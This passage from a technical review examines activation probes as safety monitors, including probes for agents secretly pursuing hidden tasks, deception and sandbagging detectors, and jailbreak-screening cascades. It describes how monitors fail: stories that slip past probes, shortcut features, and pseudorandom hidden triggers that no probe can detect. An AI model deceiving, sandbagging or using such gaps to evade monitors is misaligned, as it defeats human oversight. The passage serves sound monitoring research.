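| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| MLP, last token | −12.5 | – |
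| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

At the last token, the MLP lost as much recall as the linear probe. Averaging over 16 tokens with a linear readout removed nearly all of the loss. This is the clearest evidence that pooling can help when switching from a linear probe to an MLP does not, although it comes from one model, one layer and one kind of disturbance.

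Pooling can also make a probe worse. With typos throughout the message, the mean-pooled MLP lost more than twice as much recall as the last-token linear probe. A mean includes every corrupted token, while attention and max pooling can pick out the informative ones. The MLP itself may also have contributed to the loss, but David and colleagues didn't test a mean-pooled linear probe, so the two effects can't be separated.

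Changing where the probe reads worked as well as pooling did. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to each message, trained a linear probe at the end of it, and then discarded the added text so that the model could reply as usual. The disturbance from typos near the end of a message mostly fades by the end of the added text, and these typos lowered recall by only 0.6 points. When typos were added to the training data instead, recall still fell by 3.7 points. The appended text also helped on unfamiliar data without typos, raising the linear probe's accuracy on datasets held out of training from 77.5% to 81.5%, close to the maximum probe's 82.1%.

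### Reading several layers

A readout can combine layers as well as tokens. The simplest way is to concatenate the activations of several layers and train a linear probe on the result. For two layers, the probe computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b, the sum of one linear score per layer, with all the weights trained together. Six layers with d = 4,096 need 24,577 parameters, very few compared with an MLP.

*Telling FIBS* compares four probe designs that read the same six layers and are trained on most of its labelled transcripts. The linear and MLP ensembles train a separate probe at each layer, using only the last token, and average the results. The covariance probe joins the six layers at every token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and bases its score on the averages of those numbers and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information across tokens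 and then across layers.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent works on a user's task while secretly pursuing another one. After each of the agent's steps, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". On the larger models, the four designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's largest model in the comparison. The recall figures below use thresholds set on the test data to give a 1% false positive rate.

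| Design | Parameters for Kimi K3 | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Recall, Kimi K3 | Recall, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught twice as many of the agent's suspect steps as the MLP ensemble while using half as many parameters, so its advantage can't come from size alone. The covariance and axial probes also beat the two ensembles on BashArena, a second agent benchmark. On Kimi K3, the probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 and the ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.85, whichever of three questions the researchers appended.

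The MLP may do worse on Kimi K3 partly because of tuning. The researchers chose the training settings on another model, Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings ranked sixth of 32 for the MLP on Kimi K3. The best settings would have raised its validation AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, an Nvidia model, the recall ranking is almost reversed and the linear ensemble has the highest recall, so a wider span doesn't always help.

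The designs probably perform so similarly on most models because of the appended question. As in prompted probing, the model does much of the pooling itself, and even the covariance and axial probes read only the question and answer tokens.

*Telling FIBS* also varies the number of training transcripts from 3,000 to 153,000. At 3,000, results on Qwen3.5-397B varied widely between random training samples, most of all for the axial probe, so no design was reliably best at that size. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble beat the MLP ensemble at 39,000 transcripts but lost to it on the full set. Over that range the MLP ensemble gained 0.175 AUROC and the linear ensemble only 0.007. Since the MLP ensemble finished about 0.05 ahead, it must have been more than 0.1 behind at 39,000. The covariance probe gained only 0.002, so it was already ahead of both ensembles at 39,000. The Kimi K3 comparison relies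 on a single training sample at 39,000, and no design gained more than 0.01 over the same range on the other two models.

Added capacity therefore tends to help more in pooling and span than in the function applied to each activation, but "capacity" is a slightly misleading word because some of the largest improvements, such as changing from a mean to an EMA, add no parameters and need no extra training labels. The builder still needs some long texts, including harmless ones, to check that the new rule doesn't raise too many false alarms. The covariance and axial probes, by contrast, have millions of parameters, and *Telling FIBS* gives no evidence that a few hundred transcripts would be enough to train them.

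### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A probe need not decide every case. In a cascade, a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. A prompt that scores below τ₁ counts as harmless, one above τ₂ raises an alarm, and a language model judges those in between. If the language model receives a fraction f of the prompts, the average cost per prompt is

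cost of the probe + f × cost of the language model

The procedure for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every validation prompt to the language model. It then moves prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range, always taking those that add the least error per language model call avoided.

The cascade ran the rolling attention probe first and sent fewer than a tenth of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with lower error than either classifier alone. It could also match Flash's error at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. A cascade can outperform both classifiers because they make different mistakes, and the probe is sometimes confident and correct where the language model is wrong.

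The weak point is an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because it never reaches the language model. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%, a problem that better pooling doesn't solve.

Anthropic has tested a cascade against human attackers. Its earlier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened prompts and replies with separate language models. This added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first tried a cascade of two language models. The smaller one accounted for about 77% of the cost because it had to read all the traffic, so they replaced it with a linear probe.

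That probe gets its expressiveness from reading activations across several layers, joined into one vector, and from averaging its scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. It must also score a reply while the model is still writing it, although each training label covers a whole exchange. Labeling every token in a harmful exchange as harmful would train the probe to flag innocuous openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens that matter most for the classification. They found both this weighting and the sliding window crucial to performance.

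If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The full system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two language models and flags 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how well the linear probe alone would resist the same attackers.

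## What a probe's success or failure shows about the model

If a safety team only wants a probe to detect a behaviour, it doesn't matter whether the computation happens in the model or in the probe. A probe that combines several features in its own hidden layer is as useful as one that reads a feature the model has already computed, provided both work in deployment. But the team may also want to learn what the model represents, for example whether it represents its own reply as false. A high score doesn't prove that it does, and is weak evidence if the probe could have scored as well on a model without that representation.

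*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects the conclusions that researchers have drawn from probing results. Some took a good score to show that a representation was high-quality, others that it held the probed property in a readable form, and a few that the model used the property. Many took a poor score to show that the property was absent. All of these inferences depend on how expressive the probe is, and researchers disagree about whether a more expressive probe makes them more or less reliable.

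### The argument for simple probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe reveals structure in a model's representation or has just learned the task itself. The worry rests on three premises:

1. The researcher wants to know what the model has computed, which is a narrower question than what anyone could compute from its activations.
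2. Activations preserve nearly all the details of the input.
3. With enough training data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from activations that preserve those details.

If all three hold, the success of a very expressive probe is hardly evidence about the model. A simple probe can compute less on its own, so its success is better evidence that the model did the computation.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can do without the model's help. They started from part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task they drew a random tag for every distinct word and applied it to all occurrences of that word, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. No language model can have learned these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity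 is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
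| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP with one large hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the default linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its tiny advantage in tagging may therefore come entirely from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removes much of the memorisation and barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. The default linear probe also got 71% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too.

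A neural probe can also create distinctions of its own. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often mistagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP itself combined a feature for plural endings with a separate one for proper nouns.

A probe can also have low selectivity while extracting real information. In a harder task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which is linear in each of the two words' activations. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7 and the bilinear probe's was 6.6. When Hewitt and Liang tuned every design for selectivity, they still found MLPs the most accurate and concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

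Safety probes usually score whole texts, but Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. One possible control task for a deception probe is to give each scenario a random label, train the probe on those labels, and test it on new transcripts of the same scenarios. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise individual scenarios, so it could have used this as a shortcut when trained on the real labels.

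### Control scores also depend on the activations

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends partly on the network being probed, although control tasks are meant to isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared probes on the language model GPT-2 with probes on a copy that had random weights. On random tags, an MLP probe's accuracy was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one, and a linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%. The trained activations evidently make individual words easier to recognise. Low selectivity can therefore result from a representation in which word identity is prominent, as well as from a probe with too much capacity.

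A network with random weights is a useful baseline for the real task too. The linear probe tagged 89.6% of words correctly from the trained GPT-2 and 38.8% from the random copy, while the MLP probe tagged 94.0% and 47.9% correctly. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. The random network preserves enough information about its input for both probes to learn much of the task themselves, so only the gap between the two networks can reflect what GPT-2 learned in training.

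Even a selective linear probe that easily beats this baseline shows only that the information is present in the activations. Belinkov describes experiments with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the model's task. Finding out whether the model uses a property requires a causal test that changes the activations, for example by steering.

### The argument for the best-performing probe

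Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached the opposite conclusion from a different starting point. Their first premise is that probing should measure the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activations. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But no probe can have a lower expected log loss than the ideal reader, so a probe with expected loss H_q gives a lower bound:

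I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q

The bound falls short by exactly the average divergence between the probe's predicted probabilities and the true ones, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest estimate, however complex that probe is. On this view, a probe shows that the activations contain the information by learning the task from them, so it makes no sense to ask whether the probe extracted the information or learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object to penalising probes for memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

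For English part-of-speech tags, they estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, another early language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A probe on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, had a loss of 0.39 bits. BERT's use of context therefore added only 0.16 bits, because most words have the same tag in nearly every context.

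In Turkish, the probes extracted 0.13 bits less information from BERT than from fastText. BERT's activations can't actually contain less, because an activation almost certainly determines which word it belongs to. With about 38,000 training words, the probes had failed to extract all the information, even though Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

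The information-theoretic argument supports choosing the probe with the lowest loss on new data, which need not be the most expressive one. With 300 labelled transcripts, a linear probe with good regularisation may well have the lowest loss.

### Why the text is at least as informative as the activations

The argument for the best-performing probe has an awkward consequence. A model computes its activations R from the text S, so anyone who can predict a property from R can also predict it from S, by running the model first. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, by which no amount of processing adds information:

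I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

If different sentences always produce different activations, an ideal reader can recover the text from the activations, so the two contain the same information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model.

The same holds for safety labels, including labels for the model's own beliefs. An ideal probe for harmful requests would do as well on an early layer that preserves the whole request as on a late one, even if the model only computes whether the request is harmful in its late layers. Once the weights are fixed, the text determines the activations and whatever belief they encode, so a probe with unlimited computing power could recover that belief from the text by simulating the model.

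Real readers have limited computing power, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this limit into the definition of information. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach with access to R, and H_V(T) the lowest it can reach without. The usable information is

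I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors, it is the variance that linear regression explains, up to scale. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase with processing. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use hardly any of it until someone decrypts it. A language model's layers can similarly make information more usable to a linear readout.

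The definition removes much of the disagreement. Researchers who prefer linear probes measure what a linear reader can use, while the argument by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concerns an unlimited reader. Both quantities are legitimate, but only the first depends on how far the model has processed its input. The choice of V also matters for maps between spaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that looser limits on the mapping may allow too many claims about representation.

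### Putting a price on complexity

Instead of choosing a fixed limit on the probe, a researcher can charge it for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels. One way to compute it is the online code, which works in stages:

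1. Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, which costs −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
4. They repeat the last two steps with growing training sets until Bob has every label.

A probe that needs many labels before it predicts well requires more bits for the early blocks. Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no labels and Alice sends them in blocks that end at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 25 bits. If a linear probe then needs 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 bits per label in the remaining blocks, the total is 175 bits. An MLP that needs 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 predicts better by the last block but takes 189 bits in total. Description length is closely related to the area under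 a learning curve, so a builder who has already plotted one can compute it with little extra work.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the layer would seem to represent the random tags better. The online code gave the expected ordering, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. A different code, which encodes the probe's weights directly and prunes unneeded units, kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

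Measuring the description length of a probe's weights requires a prior over them, and the result depends on which prior the researcher picks. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raised this objection and proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of one number. They trained many probes, plotted their accuracy against their complexity, and kept those that no other probe beat on both. One of their complexity measures is how well a probe can fit training data with shuffled labels.

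Their results also show the problem with seeking only simplicity in a probe. In part-of-speech tagging, the simplest probes did best on a code that gives each word its own entry and uses no language model. Looking up each word's usual tag gets 86% of English words right, so the task hardly needs a model. On full grammatical parsing, which depends on the whole sentence, BERT clearly beat fastText. Their summary score, the area under the accuracy-complexity curve, was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText in English.

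An easy concept is a poor test of what a model represents. If counting words such as "bomb" nearly solves the task, a linear probe, an MLP and a word list will all score well.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns that concern into a measurement. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the score that the full input allows. A probe's normalised score is

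(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg trained transformers to estimate an average effect from several simulated studies, and probed them for the studies' combined precision. When the test data changed, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data were less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score, which places the probe's result between the two, went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was still capturing about the same share of the available information, so the drop in explained variance does not indicate a worse representation.

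Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, using floors computed from the text alone. Some held up, but the text largely explained others. Someone building a safety probe can compute such a floor by training a classifier on word counts. If that classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.90, a probe's score of 0.92 is weak evidence that the model has computed anything beyond what word counts capture.

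### What a linear probe's failure shows

Take the earlier example of an activation that stores only p, whether a reply agrees with the user's claim, and q, whether the claim is true (+1 for yes, −1 for no). The reply is false when exactly one of the two is +1, so falsehood is the exclusive-or of agreement and truth:

| p | q | Product pq | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | false |
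| −1 | +1 | −1 | false |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | true |

If the four cases are equally common, p and q are each +1 in half of the true replies and half of the false ones. Logistic regression therefore sets both weights to zero and scores 50%. A hand-picked threshold can get three of the four cases right, but the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. If the builder adds the product pq as a third input, a linear probe scores 100%. The activation contains one bit of information about the label with or without this input, but adding it raises the information usable by a linear probe from zero bits to one.

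The linear probe may thus have failed because the activations lack the information, because they encode p and q only separately, or because they encode the combination in a form that no linear function can read. If an MLP then scores 100%, the information is there, but that doesn't show whether the model itself ever combines p and q. Comparing layers can help. If a linear probe fails at layer 8 and succeeds at layer 16, the model has probably computed the combination in between. The earlier CLIP comparison fits this pattern, because the MLP outperformed the linear probe only in the early layers.

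The same example shows how a linear probe's success can mislead. If 90% of the users' claims are true, a reply that disagrees is false 90% of the time. A linear probe that reads only p reaches 90% accuracy and looks like a lie detector, although it detects only disagreement.

### The Othello board

A linear probe's failure misled researchers in this way when they studied a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of legal moves without giving it the rules or a board. Only 0.01% of its top predictions for the next move were illegal.

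Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, while an MLP's fell to 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the MLP's error stayed above 25%, so its low error on the trained model didn't come simply from computing the board from traces of the moves. They also altered the activations until the MLP's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board and used it.

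The linear probes' error rates suggest that they could detect which squares were occupied but not the colour of the discs. About 47% of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour would be wrong on half of those, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes' error rates on the trained models were between 20.4% and 24.3% at every layer.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then reached high accuracy by layer 4. The new labels suit the task because the model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

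The colour of a disc is another exclusive-or. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let r be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The product m·r is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by r, while an MLP probe can.

Later experiments support the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer model, and *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the result on several variants of the game. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), edits along the linear directions also change the predicted moves. Linear probes are still less accurate than the MLP probe. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports an error of under 10% for the relabelled linear probes and 1.7%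 for the MLP.

This case supports both sides of the debate. The expressive probe found information that the model uses and the linear probes missed, but it also gave a wrong impression of how the model stores it. A safety team whose linear probe fails should therefore try other definitions of the concept before concluding that the model doesn't represent it. For example, a model playing a character might represent whether a statement fits the character's beliefs more directly than whether it is true.

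### How far the linear representation hypothesis holds

Othello is one of several cases in which researchers expected a complicated representation and found linear directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to decode the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2. Similarly, for safety concepts, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites a linear probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

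These successes support the weak version of the hypothesis but can't establish the strong version, which covers every feature, because a researcher who searches with linear probes will find only the features that linear probes can read.

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Day k then has the coordinates

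(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

No single direction puts the days of the week in order, because they lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A linear probe can still detect any one day. Along the direction of Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. A linear probe can also detect the weekend, because its two days are adjacent. It can't detect "Monday or Thursday" from the circle's two coordinates, because no straight line separates those two days from the other five. Whether a linear probe can read a circular feature therefore depends on the label. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues mention a related finding by Reif and colleagues that BERT often encodes a word's position along a spiral.

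Onion representations are a more serious exception because they store several values along the same direction at different scales. Csordás and colleagues described them in 2024 in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence. In a simplified version, a network stores two values a and b, each +1 or −1, as the single number h = a + b/2. The sign of h gives a. To find b, a probe first has to subtract a from h, like peeling off an outer layer. Since b is +1 when h is 1.5 or −0.5, and −1 when h is 0.5 or −1.5, no threshold on h can recover it, but a small MLP can. This is good evidence that neural networks can learn formats that a linear probe can't read, but small networks trained to copy sequences may be a poor guide to large language models, which have far more room to give each feature its own direction.

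A model may represent each form of deception linearly without using one direction for all of them. Haralambiev cites work by Boxo and colleagues that found several linear directions for deception across a model's layers. Natarajan and colleagues found that their single deception probe did far worse across datasets than probes trained on matching data, which also suggests this.

This effect can be large. Suppose there are ten kinds of deception, and each shifts the activation by four standard deviations of the noise along its own direction, perpendicular to the other nine. A separate linear probe for each kind has an AUROC of 0.998. A single linear probe that weights all ten directions equally sees a shift of only 4/√10, or 1.26 standard deviations, and its AUROC is 0.81. Taking the highest of the ten separate scores would work much better, but the combined probe is then nonlinear. But different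 directions could also come from differences in topic and style between the datasets. Haralambiev cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that different misaligned models converge on similar directions, which suggests that at least some kinds of misbehaviour have a common core.

### Conditions that no probe could learn

In each of these exceptions, a sufficiently expressive probe might still succeed. But suppose a model misbehaves exactly when its input meets a hidden condition, and an auditor trains a probe on labelled examples to predict when that happens. Haralambiev argues that for some hidden conditions, every probe will fail, whether linear or neural. The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it.

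If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with the secret key but whose outputs are practically indistinguishable from coin flips without it. If the hidden condition depends on such a function, a probe that predicted the condition noticeably better than chance on new inputs would also distinguish the function from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption. More labels don't help, as long as their number and the probe's running time stay feasible. The input completely determines the label, but practically none of that information is usable, as with an encrypted message.

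The theorem holds for an auditor who sees only the inputs. Haralambiev extends it to activations, arguing that a model computes them efficiently from the inputs, but the extension covers only activations that someone without the key could compute, such as those from layers before the model checks the condition. A model that acts on the condition has to evaluate it, so its weights must contain the key in some form. After that evaluation, the result may lie along a single direction, where a linear probe could easily read it.

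It is also unclear whether such conditions arise in practice. Haralambiev hypothesizes that ordinary safety training could push models towards them. But most conditions that developers worry about, such as a model's belief that nobody is watching, are far more regular than a pseudorandom function.

Haralambiev also argues, without relying on cryptography, that a deception probe won't catch a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right. Deception probes are supposed to detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and this model has no such conflict. A low score is therefore correct, and a team would need a probe for something else, such as hostility towards the user, to catch the model.

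## Testing a readout on data unlike its training data

Many of the comparisons so far tested readouts on text from the same source as their training data. In use, a monitor also receives text from users, languages and tasks that were not in its training data, and a deception probe trained on imitated deception has to detect real deception. On such text, a readout's performance depends partly on whether it is linear or neural, but more on which distinctions it had to learn to fit its training data.

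### How linear and neural scores extrapolate

Suppose a new activation lies at distance t from a typical training activation x₀, in the direction u. A linear readout gives it the score

w·x₀ + b + t(w·u)

which changes at the constant rate w·u however far the activation moves. The score of an MLP with one hidden layer consists of straight segments, because each ReLU unit switches on or off at most once along the way. Beyond the last switch, the slope is

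Σ vⱼ(wⱼ·u), summed over the units with wⱼ·u > 0

where wⱼ holds the weights into unit j and vⱼ is the weight on its output. Far from the data the MLP is therefore linear too, but its slope there may have little to do with its slope inside the training range. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training example, it receives no gradient, so its weights keep their random starting values apart from any shrinkage by weight decay.

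Suppose a single feature z runs from −1 to 1 in the training data. A linear readout computes 3z, and an MLP computes 3z − 5·ReLU(z − 1.2). The two scores are identical when z is at most 1.2, so no test on data from the training range could reveal the difference. At z = 5, the linear score is 15 and the MLP's is −4, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 99.99997% and 2%. The linear readout may be the less accurate of the two. For example, if z measures how violent the vocabulary is, an activation with z = 5 may come from a war novel, and the linear readout would assign a probability of almost 100% that the text is harmful.

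Activations do leave the training range in practice. The interpretability company Goodfire built a monitor for Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* mentions that activations grow in magnitude as the context gets longer. Doubling an activation x doubles w·x, so a linear readout's scores become more extreme in long texts. Goodfire limited this effect by splitting every text into pieces of 128 tokens.

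A shift that moves every activation by the same vector δ is much less harmful to a linear readout. Every score moves by w·δ, so the ranking and AUROC within the new setting stay the same, but the threshold must also move by w·δ to keep the same error rates. For example, if harmless scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold allows 1% false positives, an upward shift of 1 in the scores raises the false positive rate to 9% if the threshold isn't changed. The same kind of shift can change an MLP's ranking, because it can switch some of the MLP's units on or off.

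Updating the monitored model can affect both types of readout this way. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while the model changed. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases for a linear probe and in seven of nine for an MLP, while the MLP's AUROC changed by less than 0.01. Resetting the threshold brought the false positive rate to within a factor of two of its target in all nine cases for both probes.

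### How a probe comes to rely on a shortcut

Data can also shift in ways that a new threshold can't fix. Suppose an activation has two features. The genuine feature g measures whether the model has computed that its reply is false, and the shortcut h measures whether the system prompt asked for deception. Let y be +1 for deceptive transcripts and −1 for honest ones. In the training data, both features have mean y, but g has standard deviation 1 and h has standard deviation 0.5, so h tracks the label with less noise.

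With unlimited labels, logistic regression learns the score 2g + 8h. It gives the shortcut four times the weight of the genuine feature because it divides each feature's signal by its noise variance, which is the right thing to do on the training distribution. The table shows the AUROC in three test settings:

| Relation between shortcut and label at test time | Probe on both features | Probe on g alone |
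|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| No relation | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Reversed | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The reversed case could arise if a model deceives only when its prompt asks for honesty. A typical deceptive transcript then has g = 1, h = −1 and a score of −6, which the probe converts into a 0.2% probability of deception.

More labels from the same source wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited labels. Adding a hidden layer wouldn't help either, because the best possible classifier for this training distribution is linear, and a well-trained MLP would converge on the same function. The probe on g alone scores worse on any test data that resembles the training data, so anyone choosing a probe by ordinary validation would reject it.

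### Deception probes on unfamiliar datasets

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether probes trained on simple material could detect more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set paired true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, the design that Bajwa and Poesio later followed. The other contained short role-playing scenarios. The tests included cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probes achieved the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 mentioned earlier on these tests.

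Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chats unrelated to deception. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the test scenarios. The ordinary chats did not resemble those scenarios, so the probe may flag more than 1% of the honest replies within them. The researchers judged the performance promising but insufficient for a robust defence.

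Results on a smaller model were much weaker. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on the role-playing scenarios with activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets (Confirm and Report), and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on labels from the test datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when the activations were compressed to the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Those components therefore contained linearly readable information about the test labels, but training on the role-playing labels gave the probe a different direction.

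To find out whether role-playing data could ever yield a good direction, Yoo and Skapars selected principal components one at a time:

1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, fit a probe to the role-playing labels using that component and those already chosen.
3. Keep the component that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset.
4. Stop when no component adds more than 0.001, and score the probe on target examples that played no part in the selection.

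The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on target labels, although all the weights came from the role-playing data. The selection used target labels, so these figures are an upper limit on what a builder without such labels could achieve.

Simpler ways of choosing the components failed. Using those with the most variance gave far worse results on the two harder datasets, and using those with the largest weights in the original probe gave no improvement over the full activation. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would hold in other settings. A probe on the 19 components it rated highest scored 0.881 on Report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The experiments cover one model, one layer and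 one training set, but they show that a linear probe can fail to transfer even when a linear solution exists, a failure that an extra hidden layer would not correct.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the shortcuts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. In the basic test, false answers came from the character and true ones from the default assistant, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the system prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's system prompt.

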